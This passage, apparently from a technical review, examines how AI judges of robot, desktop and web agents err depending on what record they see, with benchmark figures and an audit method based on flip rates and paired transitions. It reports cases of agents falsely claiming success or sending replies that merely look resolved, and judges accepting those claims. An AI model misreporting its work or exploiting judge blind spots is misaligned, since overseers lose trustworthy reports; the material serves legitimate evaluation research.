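The prompt also stated that all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, but the example contains negative ones. It gave no units and did not identify the vertical axis. It left out how far the gripper was open, which would matter for picking up a cup but not for pressing a button.

The method still trained good policies on some tasks. On the button and drawer-opening tasks, its success rate matched that of an agent trained on the simulator's reward. But this success didn't come only from the judge's labels. GPT-4o-mini also wrote an improved version of each preferred segment, which the method automatically labelled as better, and removing these imagined segments hurt performance badly. With the larger GPT-4o, label accuracy on the drawer-opening task rose, and the model labelled more pairs as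 ties.

### What a camera adds

A well-aimed camera could show whether the cup's handle is between the fingers. It could also show objects that nobody thought to list. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested how well judges use such images by running 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. Most were specialised reward models, which score a robot's progress or success, and seven were general vision-language models.

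To produce the ground truth, annotators went through each run frame by frame and marked when the robot completed a step, failed an attempt or undid something. A program then turned these time-stamped events into a progress score that falls when the robot loses earlier progress. The researchers also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task, and over a third did not fully do so.

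Four groups of videos, which they call contrast suites, separate real success from things that usually go with it.

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but does not water the plant | Score it below a run that waters the plant |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a run that uses the right basket |
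| Lost progress | The robot shelves books, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Hidden evidence | The camera shows the front of a drawer while an object goes inside | Withhold judgement or express less certainty |

The last suite directly measures how rendering changes a verdict, because the run stays the same and only the camera changes. In one successful run, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the placement. Across the suite, views with less evidence lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 models that the researchers could test this way.

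Some views showed nothing of the task. When comparing two such images, six of the seven general models reported progress in 55–99% of cases. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer, so these results don't show whether the models detected that the evidence was missing. When the same models scored a whole sequence of images, their scores stayed almost constant. Testing whether a judge will report that it cannot see the task requires a prompt that allows that answer.

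Extra camera views help some judges. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments in clips filmed by three synchronised cameras, it detected changes in progress much better with all three views than with the main view alone. When models scored whole sequences, all four general models tested did better with a majority vote over separate views than with one prompt containing all the views. Several specialised models also gained from extra views, but their answers changed depending on which camera supplied the main view, so the order and role of the images are also part of the rendering.

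### Beating a judge that never looks

Liang and colleagues sampled the videos once per second and checked whether each model recognised rises and falls in progress. The main score, macro-F1, averages the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. About 90% of the changes were rises, so always predicting a rise gives an F1 of about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, for a macro-F1 of 0.474. This is higher than the scores of 9 of the 18 specialised single-camera models.

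The table compares this predictor with some of the tested models. "Pairs" means the model compared two moments at a time, and "sequence" means it scored the whole sampled video in one prompt.

| Model, one camera | Macro-F1 | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rising" | 0.474 | 0% | none predicted |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | 0.632 | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.553 | 24% | 74% |
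| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 0.624 | 24% | 70% |
| VLAC-Cut, best specialised model | 0.596 | 27% | 28% |
| RoboReward | 0.241 | 4% | 21% |

The scoring penalizes models with coarse scales. RoboReward has only five grades, and its grade stayed the same in 73% of cases, which all counted as errors. It was much better at judging whole runs. Of the tenth of runs it graded highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

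The strongest general models could also rank whole runs. Among runs of the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one in 85% of cases, compared with 44% expected from random choice. It gave success-level scores to 6% of the failed runs in the suites for ineffective actions and broken constraints, while the specialised model VLAC-8B gave such scores to 72%.

So a judge can be good at comparing finished runs and poor at noticing when something goes wrong. Detection also depends on the type of failure. General models noticed falls after a dropped object more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would explain. They barely exceeded that rate when a robot put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction.

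A common older test would miss these weaknesses. It measures whether a judge's score rises over time in videos of successful attempts, so a judge that based its score only on elapsed time would get a perfect result.

Finer time steps make the criterion harder to define. In *FLORA*, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) asked models to label half-second steps as normal, suboptimal or failures. GPT-6 Astra detected none of the failure steps. Their own model, Flora-Rewarder, detected 53.3%, but it also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures, so most of its failure labels would be wrong if failures are rare.

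Despite its score of zero, Astra could detect some bad actions. In one example, both models described a falling component, but only Flora-Rewarder called it a failure. On a broader measure of bad actions, their F1 scores were close, at 44.8 and 47.7 out of 100. Astra may have used a different cutoff between "suboptimal" and "failure", and Flora-Rewarder had the advantage of training on human labels of action quality.

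### When the video is all there is

Developers use video generators to make synthetic videos of robots carrying out instructions, and then train policies on them. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges could tell whether such videos showed the completed task. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, reached an F1 of 69.5% and an accuracy of 74.4% on 468 human-labeled videos.

These two figures imply that between 29% and 55% of the videos showed a completed task. A judge that accepted every video would therefore have an F1 between 45% and 71%, so 69.5% is a modest result. Some judges approved too many videos and one rejected too many, but combining them did not cancel their biases. Khose and colleagues did not test a proprietary frontier model, and the other judges had only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

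The human labels describe what the videos show, so they don't depend on anything the camera missed. Unless the judges received too few frames, they erred by misreading the images or by applying a different standard of success.

### Choosing frames is also rendering

Even a well-placed camera produces far more images than most judges receive. The reward model in *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gets the instruction and at most eight frames, but no simulator state. One is the current frame, and the others come from evenly spaced earlier moments. In a 60-second run, eight frames are about 8.6 seconds apart. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again within 3 seconds, the chance that any frame shows the drop is about 3/8.6, or 35%.

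Whether that matters depends on the question. The last frame may be enough to tell whether the cup reached the shelf, but the judge would need the frames in between to tell whether the robot dropped it on the way. If the robot did drop it and none of those frames shows the drop, approving the run is an omission error, however good the model is at reading images.

Zhao and colleagues compared three frame limits on simulated runs. Progress error is the average distance from the reference score on a scale from 0 to 1. The success score is the chance that the model ranks a successful run above a failed one.

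| Maximum frames | Progress error | Success score | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.992 | 90 ms |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.995 | 148 ms |
| 12 | 0.095 | 0.997 | 215 ms |

Extra frames helped little on average and slowed the model. This supports a limit of eight frames for these tasks, but it is weak evidence that eight frames capture brief events. The success labels came from the simulator and concerned the end of the run, which the current frame always shows. The progress labels came from a multimodal model that scored at most 16 moments per run. If a drop and recovery fell between those moments, the labels missed them too, and the test would not count missing them as an error.

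The reward model scored 0.76 at detecting whether the robot recovered from a failure, compared with about 0.94 at identifying the type of failure. Missing frames could be one reason, since recognising a recovery requires seeing both the failure and what came later, but the experiment does not separate this from other causes.

Eight frames were enough to produce a useful reward in simulation. On five tasks, training with the model's scores and penalties for failures raised the average success rate from 38.0% to 50.6%, compared with 40.8% when training used only the simulator's final success signal. Most of the gain came from the penalties, since a version that rewarded only progress and success reached 40.0%. The reward model had been trained on simulated tasks of the same kind, so a physical robot in an unfamiliar room would be a much harder test.

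### What each input can support

Text is most useful for quantities that a physical robot measures itself, such as its arm position, its gripper opening and the force on its fingers. With sensible rounding and a stated margin of error, a judge can use text to check distance, contact and speed, but not anything the renderer left out, such as a spill or a second cup. If a camera system supplies the list of object positions, the list also includes that system's mistakes, which the judge cannot detect.

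Images can show which object the robot moved and where that object ended up, but they are poor at showing how firmly a gripper holds a cup. Current judges can use images to choose among finished runs or filter out bad ones, if the decisive object is in view. These judges are not reliable enough to stop a robot as soon as something goes wrong or to reward it second by second. A training reward must be even more reliable, because training will push the robot toward motions that look like progress.

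Giving a judge both text and images should help when each supplies what the other lacks. For the cup, the finger sensor can detect that something is between the fingers, and the image can show that it is the handle. There is little direct evidence for this benefit. In Wong and colleagues' tests of acting models, adding images to text did not reliably help. Tu and colleagues compared their text-based method with one that judged pairs of images. With the image-based method, the robot located the drawer handle but failed to pull it. However, only their own method had the imagined segments, and the image judge was shown single moments instead of ten steps. None of these robot studies tested the same judge on the same runs with text alone, images alone, and both together.

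Until someone runs that comparison, separate verdicts are safer than one verdict from a combined prompt. If the image judge reports a grip while the sensor shows that the fingers closed completely, the robot should stop and a person should check.

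## Judging computer and web agents from partial records

A robot's software has to estimate much of the state, but a computer stores its own state exactly, down to each spreadsheet cell and database row. A judge of a computer or web agent rarely reads that stored state. It usually reads a record of the agent's actions and what appeared on the screen, which may not include the fact needed to judge the agent.

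### What each kind of record leaves out

One task in *AJ-Bench* asks an agent to move an image to the right side of slide 2. The *action log* lists the agent's mouse actions, including a drag from (325, 364) to (700, 364), and ends with "DONE". The log shows that the pointer moved right, but not whether the image was under it. It names a screenshot file for each step, but a judge that reads only the log never sees the screenshots.

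An *accessibility tree* fills this gap. It is a text outline of the elements on a page or in a window, like those that screen readers use for blind people. It lists each element's type and name, and often its position and state, such as whether a box is ticked. Here, the tree listed "Picture 3" at (364, 415) before the drag and at (930, 412), in the right half of the slide, afterwards.

A judge that combines the two records has to match their coordinates. The log gives every position twice, once in the agent's coordinates and once in screen coordinates, which are 1.5 times as large. The image is 256 pixels wide and high. The drag starts inside it in screen coordinates, at (487, 546), but outside it in the agent's coordinates. A judge that compared the agent's coordinates with the tree would wrongly conclude that the agent had missed the image.

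Trees omit most visual information, such as colours and the content of pictures that have no description. They can also be too long for the prompt. The instructions in *AJ-Bench* warn judges that a tree may be cut off and that the names in it may differ from those in the task.

A screenshot shows the layout, but not the part of a page below the window, the formula behind a number, or whether the agent saved the file. A terminal excerpt contains only the lines visible at one moment. The agent's written reasoning and final message can mention things that no other record shows, but they can also describe things that never happened.

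### Web judges with and without the page

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested judges on partial records of 1,302 runs by four web agents. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to using office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether it got stuck in a loop. They could also consult the accessibility trees and the environment, so comparing a judge's verdicts with their labels can reveal errors caused by information missing from the judge's prompt. A second expert checked one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

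The researchers tested twelve judges. Nine used the researchers' own design, which gives the judge the goal and the web address, action and reasoning at every step, but only the last page, usually as a screenshot or a tree. The best judge, GPT-4o with the tree, had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. It accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. About 27% of the test runs succeeded, so these figures imply that it accepted about 13% of the failed runs.

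Four models judged runs using each format, and all accepted 3 to 8 percentage points more of the successful runs when given the tree instead of the screenshot. Precision changed by at most 3 points, and not always in the same direction, so neither format was clearly better.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini both kinds of page or neither. The column for accepted failures is calculated from the other figures.

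| Last page shown as | Precision | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Loops found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 17% | 59.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% | 18.5% |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 18% | 16.8% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge, because precision was lower with both than with the screenshot alone. But the judge given both also accepted more of the successful runs, so the extra information involves a trade-off when judging success. The figures for loops are better evidence of distraction. A loop is largely visible in the list of actions, which was the same in all four versions, yet adding a screenshot cut the share of loops found from 59% to 19%. The larger GPT-4o found more than 96% of loops with either kind of page, so the problem may mainly affect weaker judges.

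When GPT-4o mini saw only the log and the agent's commentary, without a page, it still did much better than a judge that accepts everything, whose precision would be 27%. Every version of the test included the commentary, so the results don't show how much GPT-4o mini relied on it.

An older judge design gives GPT-4o the last page either as a screenshot or as a model-written caption. On tasks that depend on visual details, using the caption instead of the screenshot lowered precision from 61.2% to 56.0% and the share of successes the judge accepted from 79.7% to 70.9%. On multi-step office tasks, the caption gave higher figures on both measures. This may be because a caption can omit details of a product photo but pick out the relevant text on a crowded page, though the study did not test this.

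### When the judge believes the agent

Lù and colleagues describe four common types of error by GPT-4o judges. In the first, a grounding mismatch, the agent misunderstands the page and the judge repeats the mistake. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one in its reasoning, and the judge agreed. The researchers link such errors to judges that are not given screenshots, but a screenshot of the last page would not have helped here, because it would show only the product the agent opened and not the rows it chose from.

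The second type is misleading reasoning. An agent tried several times to filter a list by an ID and then declared success, although no filter was active. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and accepted the run.

In the third type, the judge misses a detail in the instruction. A user told an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

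In the last type, the judge misunderstands what an action does. In one case, an agent had to find a driving time. The time appeared on screen, but the agent reported the task as infeasible instead of answering. The judge noted that the time was visible and accepted the run.

Mohammadi found a similar weakness when a language model, rather than a script, operated the simulated support desk. A judge told to check every step caught 44 of 50 runs in which Mohammadi had made the agent stop early. When the model ran the desk, 13 of 60 runs failed, all because the model stopped too soon, and the judge caught only 6 of them. In the other 7, the model looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The same model acted as agent and judge, which may have made the judge more lenient.

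### Reading the application's state

A program that reads the stored state does not depend on the agent's account. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such verifiers for 33 desktop applications. They gave the verifiers and a language-model judge the same checklist for 120 completed runs, and compared both with human verdicts. The judge used the actions and the agent's reasoning to pick the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then scored each checklist item from the screenshots of those steps, and could request more screenshots.

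The verifiers matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%) and the judge on 95 (79%). On single checklist items the gap was smaller, with the verifiers at 97.3% and the judge at 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole runs because a run succeeds only if every item passes, and tasks in the full benchmark have 6.9 items on average. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get every item right in only about 57% of runs. It matched the human verdict on 79%, partly because a mistake about one item doesn't change the verdict when the run fails on another.

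Some errors come from tiny visual differences. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. The two results look almost alike in a screenshot with thin grid lines, but the verifier reads the value in each cell.

Wei and colleagues report that the gap was larger for work that relies heavily on a terminal, though they give no separate figures. Suppose a program prints 400 lines into a window that shows 40, and an error appears on line 120. If the agent takes its next screenshot after the program has finished, the error has scrolled out of sight. More screenshots won't help if none was taken while the line was visible. The screen may also not show that an output file is missing, but a verifier can check for the file directly.

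Much of the verifiers' lead over the judge came from repairs. Wei and colleagues had run agents on simple tasks, compared the verifiers' results with a language model's assessment, and corrected the verifiers where they were wrong. The verifier and the model disagreed on 159 of 450 runs, and the verifier was wrong in 76 of those. One verifier had checked the wrong database for photo tags and failed an agent that had tagged every photo correctly. Before the repairs, the verifiers matched human judgments on 85.2% of the 120 runs, only 6 percentage points more than the judge.

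A program that checks agents' runs can also be too strict. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge that can inspect the environment can check its state without a separate program for each task. *AJ-Bench* compares judges that only read a record with judges that can also use tools to open web pages, read files, query databases or click through documents. It contains 516 runs on 155 tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the recorded actions to rebuild the final state. They left out office tasks where the same actions did not always lead to the same state.

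The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the score of a judge that accepts everything. This score is not in the paper and was calculated from the numbers of successes that the published error rates imply.

| Domain | GPT-5 mini, record | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, record | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | – |
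| Multi-step web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | – |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 63.9 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 66.7 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 66.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | – |

Tools raised both averages by about 13 points, and the largest gain was for GPT-5 mini on presentations, where it rejected two thirds of the successful runs without tools and 29% with them. The printed example of a presentation record, the slide task above, contains clicks and coordinates but nothing from the page. The presentation and document results come from only 42 and 24 runs, so the exact gains are uncertain.

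Access to the environment did not always prevent false acceptances. On file tasks, tools reduced the share of good runs that DeepSeek rejected from 30% to 9%, but it still accepted about half of the bad ones. On multi-step searches, it accepted 21% of the wrong items without tools and 36% with them.

Tool-using judges built on weaker models did not always beat the best judges that only read the record, although the paper concludes that they consistently did. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.0 from the record alone, below DeepSeek with tools but above GPT-5 mini with tools.

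The judges with tools also received the environment's state in different forms, and as with the web judges, no single form was best. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as the tree and screenshots together. Screenshots were best for text documents, and the combination was best for spreadsheets.

Once a judge has tools, most of its errors happen after it has gathered evidence. The researchers found that DeepSeek's errors on file tasks mostly involved misinterpreting a tool's output (56%) or reasoning wrongly from correct evidence (37%). In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in a program and changed the wrong line. The judge read the whole file, focused on the agent's edit, and never checked the line with the bug.

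A case from the other category looks more like a problem with the task. The agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared both readings of the instruction and accepted the agent's as defensible, but the benchmark's checking program requires every copy to be moved.

### Right answers without the evidence

The final state doesn't show how an agent reached its answer, and Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that the method can make a correct answer invalid. Suppose an agent searches only the ticket system and reports that nobody wrote a review of an outage. Even if no review exists, the agent would have given the same answer had there been one in a folder it never opened. Flynt calls such answers "state-invalid correct" and also applies the term to answers based on documents that were off limits or written after the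 date in the question.

The argument holds when the task includes rules about evidence, such as when an agent handles confidential files. If the user only wants to know whether a review exists, the lucky answer is still correct, although it is a poor reason to trust the agent next time. The criterion must specify whether the judge should assess the answer's correctness or the agent's evidence for it.

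GroundEval compares the agent's recorded tool calls with a *contract*, a machine-readable list of where the agent had to look and what it was allowed to use. In Flynt's main example, an agent that had never opened a wiki page said the page did not exist. Two language-model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the response 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave it 0.

This example doesn't establish the argument, because the page did exist and an ordinary answer key would have caught the wrong answer. The other two worked examples also end in wrong answers, and the paper doesn't count how many right answers rested on invalid evidence. The two judges saw only the question and the response, so their ratings can't show how a judge would do with the record of tool calls.

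Mohammadi's support desk provides better evidence. The faults its step-checking judge caught every time include 125 that changed neither the reply nor the customer's refund or referral. So the problem Flynt describes is real, but a language-model judge can detect it if the record shows the steps the agent took, at least in short and simple runs.

The same experiment shows the limits of fixed rules. A program with eight rules raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 43% of the faults that left the outcome correct, compared with 77% for the judge, because no rule covered a skipped policy lookup or an invented promise. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring a particular order of steps. It caught every skipped lookup, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real model that had passed the original checks.

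Writing a contract takes work. Flynt's simulated company has nine software systems and 72 people, and its configuration defines 25 types of causal link and 19 types of event that should follow another event. GroundEval can draft a contract by observing a run, but the draft covers only what that run touched, and a person has to notice what is missing. The same contract can test later versions of the agent, so the work is easier to justify for a daily workflow than for a single request.

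A contract can also replace the question with a simpler one. One of Flynt's questions is whether a human-resources employee could have known about a design discussion. Under the contract, the answer is no because that role has no access to meeting transcripts. The answer would be the same for an employee who had attended the discussion.

Other tasks don't suit such checks. GroundEval excludes style, persuasion and other subjective qualities. Wei and colleagues kept 17 tasks out of their benchmark because a program could not reliably check every requirement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes.

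### Sorting the errors

The papers use their own categories, but most of the cases above can be sorted into omission, misreading and unclear criterion.

| Case | Kind of error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product from the wrong row | Omission | The prompt contained only the last page, not the rows |
| Error outside the terminal window | Omission | No screenshot showed the line |
| Missing wiki page | Omission | The judges saw neither the wiki nor the tool calls |
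| Cereal left in the cart | Misreading | The log contained no purchase |
| Bug left in the program | Misreading | The judge had opened the file that contained it |
| Duplicate files | Unclear criterion | The instruction allowed two readings |
| Driving time found but not reported | Misreading or unclear criterion | The log showed the report of infeasibility, but the prompt did not explain what that action does |
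| Filter never applied | Cannot tell | The paper does not show whether the last page revealed the filter |
| Two words in one cell | Cannot tell | It depends on how sharp the judge's image was |

The last two cases could be classified if the papers printed the judge's exact input. For the spreadsheet, the log might also have shown whether the words went into one cell or two, since typing into two cells requires a key press or click between the words. But the judge used the log only to choose screenshots and then scored the items from those screenshots, so this evidence may not have been available at the scoring stage.

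It is also unclear how common each kind of error is. Lù and colleagues give examples of their four types but no counts. *AJ-Bench* gives percentages, but its category for wrong reasoning from correct evidence includes the duplicate-files case, so that category mixes misreadings with unclear criteria.

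## Testing whether the rendering changes the verdict

The causes of some errors described in the last section are unclear because the studies did not vary what the judge read. A designer with a simulator can write the same transition in several equivalent ways and count how often the verdict changes. The controls in the procedure below come from studies that varied other parts of a judge's prompt, such as images or the wording of a policy.

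### Setting up the comparison

The test set needs equal numbers of good and bad transitions, with correct verdicts from the simulator. Pairs work best, with one good transition and a copy in which changing a single fact makes the same action bad. In the 5×5 grid, "right" is a good move if there is a wall at (2,1) and a bad one if that cell is empty, so a judge that accepts both has not used the wall.

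The renderer then writes every transition in several ways. For the original grid and the move "right", six versions could look like this.

| Version | Text | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled coordinates | Agent row 3, column 1; wall row 2, column 1; key row 1, column 1 | right |
| Character map | The drawn grid, with an explanation of its symbols | right |
| Renamed symbols | The same map with new letters and a new explanation | right |
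| Reordered objects | The labelled coordinates with the key first and the agent last | right |
| Declared change of axes | Pairs are (x, y), counted from the bottom left: agent (1,1), wall (1,2), key (1,3) | right |
| Rotated grid | The grid after a quarter turn clockwise, pairs are (row, column) from the top left: agent (1,1), wall (1,2), key (1,3) | down |

The correct verdict is "accept" in every row. The last two rows contain the same numbers and differ only in the declared convention and the action. A judge that always reads pairs as (row, column) will wrongly reject "right" in the fifth row, because that reading puts the wall to the agent's right. A judge that always reads them as (x, y) from the bottom left will wrongly reject "down" in the sixth. Stating the agent's position after the move would hide both misreadings, so the audit should use the prompt the judge will get in practice,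 whether or not it includes that position.

Rotating the grid creates a new state, and to keep the correct verdict the same, any rule that mentions a direction must be rotated too. If an agent that leaves the bottom edge re-enters at the top, an agent that leaves the left edge of the rotated grid must re-enter on the right. New symbols should be neutral, because misleading names, like those in Mystery Blocksworld, instead test whether the judge can ignore a distraction.

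A program can check that the texts are equivalent by parsing each one back into a state, undoing the rotation where there is one, and comparing the results. Ordinary prose is harder to check. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy and had three annotators compare each version with the original on six points, such as its exceptions and how strict its prohibitions are.

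Everything else in the prompt must stay the same, especially the question. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, found that paraphrasing a robot's instruction could change a judge's verdict on the same run from failure to success. The answer format can also affect verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a structured rationale with its verdict, it accepted 45% of successful MiniGrid runs, down from 83%, and rejected 88% of failed runs, up from 54%.

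The software that runs the model must also stay fixed. In Mohammadi's support desk, the reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faults it could not see. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software, it flagged 20% to 26%.

### Separating chance from the effect of the rendering

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each pair of written answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices differed from its most common choice for that pair. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but in this report the *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two renderings of the same facts. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a judge that gives its less common answer 14% of the time disagrees with itself in 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of pairs of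 runs.

Verdicts on clear-cut transitions should vary less than verdicts on Yagubyan's pairs, which were chosen to be close in quality. The order of the answers was also random, which may explain some of the variation. But the verdicts remained inconsistent even with the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, set to zero.

The designer should therefore run the judge on every text at least twice. If verdicts differ more often between two renderings than between two runs of the same rendering, the difference is the effect of the rendering. Weng and colleagues call this the *excess flip rate*. Their judges decided whether recorded agent runs were safe, and the table shows how often rewording the policy changed the verdict. The first column is the sum of the other two.

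| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewording | Identical reruns that disagreed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |

In the first column, GPT-5.4-mini looks almost twice as sensitive to the wording as Claude Haiku, but most of its verdict changes were random. Its excess over random changes could be due to chance, while Claude Haiku's could not.

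A small excess can still hide a real effect. Suppose a judge accepts a transition with probability *p* in one rendering and *q* in the other. The chance that the two renderings disagree, minus the average chance that two runs of the same rendering disagree, is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

If the new rendering raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 70% for every transition, the excess is only 4 percentage points. The acceptance rates for good and bad transitions in each rendering are therefore worth listing as well.

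### What a flip proves

Suppose the designer shows a judge 200 transitions as coordinates and as a map, and 24 verdicts change. The flip rate is 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points. Each transition has one correct yes-or-no verdict, so whenever the two verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong. Adding up the errors in both renderings counts every flip once and every transition that the judge got wrong both times twice. Dividing by two gives

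average error rate = flip rate / 2 + share wrong in both renderings

The average error rate over these 400 verdicts is therefore at least 6%. This bound holds whether the flips come from the rendering or from chance, because random mistakes also count as errors. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, only that they exist, so it is useful for websites and phones, where often no program can compute the verdict.

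The bound doesn't identify the better rendering. One could be free of errors and the other wrong in 12% of cases. With labels, the designer can count how many flips each rendering got right. Suppose coordinates were right in 18 flips and the map in 6. Two equally good renderings would split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. If each were right in 12, they would be equally accurate, but about one verdict in eight would still depend on which text the judge read.

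The split was nearly even when Zhang and colleagues added mild noise to images of MiniGrid runs. Of 1,080 verdicts, 59 changed from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points even though 12.4% of the verdicts changed.

The margin of ±4.5 points assumes 200 independent cases. If the cases come from only a few mazes, the true margin is wider, because a judge may find one maze easy and another confusing. In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash judged both runs correctly in 61% of matched pairs. The 95% interval was 57% to 66% when they treated the groups of matched runs as independent, but 34% to 77% when they allowed for differences between environments.

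### Judges that never flip

A flip rate of zero doesn't show that a judge is reliable. A judge that always answers "yes", like the hypothetical one in the MiniHack comparison, never changes its verdict and is wrong on half of a balanced test set. Some real judges give nearly the same answer every time. An 8-billion-parameter model in Mohammadi's support desk flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones.

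A judge can also be wrong in the same way every time. It may reject "right" in all six versions of the example grid because it measures progress by straight-line distance, or because every version leaves out the walls. In both cases the flip rate is zero even though the verdict is wrong.

To detect these judges, the designer should use the paired transitions and report how often the judge both accepts the good transition and rejects its bad twin. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets no pair right, and one that flips a coin for each transition gets 25%. Weng and colleagues used a similar check. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignored the policy would fail this check even though it would pass the rewording test. Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction.

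### Finding the cause of an error

When the audit finds a wrong verdict, the designer can ask the judge about the steps leading up to it. The table does this for the move "right" in the example grid.

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the cell directly above the agent? | The wall | "Nothing" suggests that the judge misread the map or the axes |
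| Where is the agent after the move? | Row 3, column 2 | Another cell suggests that it misread the action or the rules of movement |
| How long is the walk to the key before and after the move? | 4 steps, then 3 | "2, then 3" suggests that it ignored the wall |
| Did the move shorten the walk? | Yes | "No" after three correct answers suggests a different criterion or a failure to combine the facts |

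The first question is about a neighbouring cell because a judge could copy the agent's coordinates from the text without understanding them. A judge may also locate the agent correctly and still misread its surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to describe single MiniGrid images, it identified the agent's position correctly in 90% of them but the cell in front of the agent in only 44%. The third question requires both distances because the walking distance and the straight-line distance are both 3 after the move.

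Each question should go in a separate prompt with the same rendering. If the judge answers them all in one conversation, its earlier answers may help it reach the right verdict, and the test would no longer measure how it judges without that help. With separate prompts, though, a correct answer shows only that the judge can extract a fact, not that it used the fact in its verdict.

The designer should also check that wrong answers aren't formatting failures. In the image test, Zhang and colleagues could at first read only 21% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, and its average score was 0.17 out of 1. After they fixed how the system generated and handled answers, they could read 99%, and the score rose to 0.79.

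These questions cannot detect an omission, because if the text leaves out the walls, a judge may correctly answer that it lists nothing above the agent. To test for an omission, the designer adds the missing field, here "wall at row 2, column 1", and asks for the verdict again. If the judge now accepts "right", the omission probably caused the error. As a control, the designer should instead add an irrelevant fact of the same length, such as "wall at row 0, column 4", because any change to the prompt could flip an unstable verdict. If the irrelevant wall corrects the verdict just as often, the missing wall was not the cause.

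Another check is to remove the wall in the simulator while keeping the incomplete text. The text is then identical for both grids, so the judge should accept "right" equally often in each. If it doesn't, some other part of the prompt is revealing the difference.

### Matched runs in GridWM-Judge

The most developed test of this kind for grids appeared first in a workshop abstract, *GridWM-Judge* (2026), and then in Zhang and colleagues' full paper. It uses six MiniGrid environments where an agent must, for example, fetch a key for a locked door, open a red door before a blue one, or cross a lava barrier through its only gap.

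For each starting layout, a program plans a successful run and makes two variants of it. One hides an early clue in the images, such as the key before the agent picks it up, but the run still succeeds. In the other, the program changes the environment, for instance by removing the goal, and repeats the same actions, which now fail. This second variant applies the one-change test to a whole run.

The abstract describes 13 vision-language models and three tasks. In the first, the model sees the current view and an action, and picks the next view from four images. In the second, it describes a single image in JSON. In the third, it reads a storyboard of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers varied the order of the images, their appearance and the wording of the prompt, and measured the share of runs that received the same verdict in every version. They call this share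 the *Judgment Consistency Rate*, and their flip rate is 1 minus that share.

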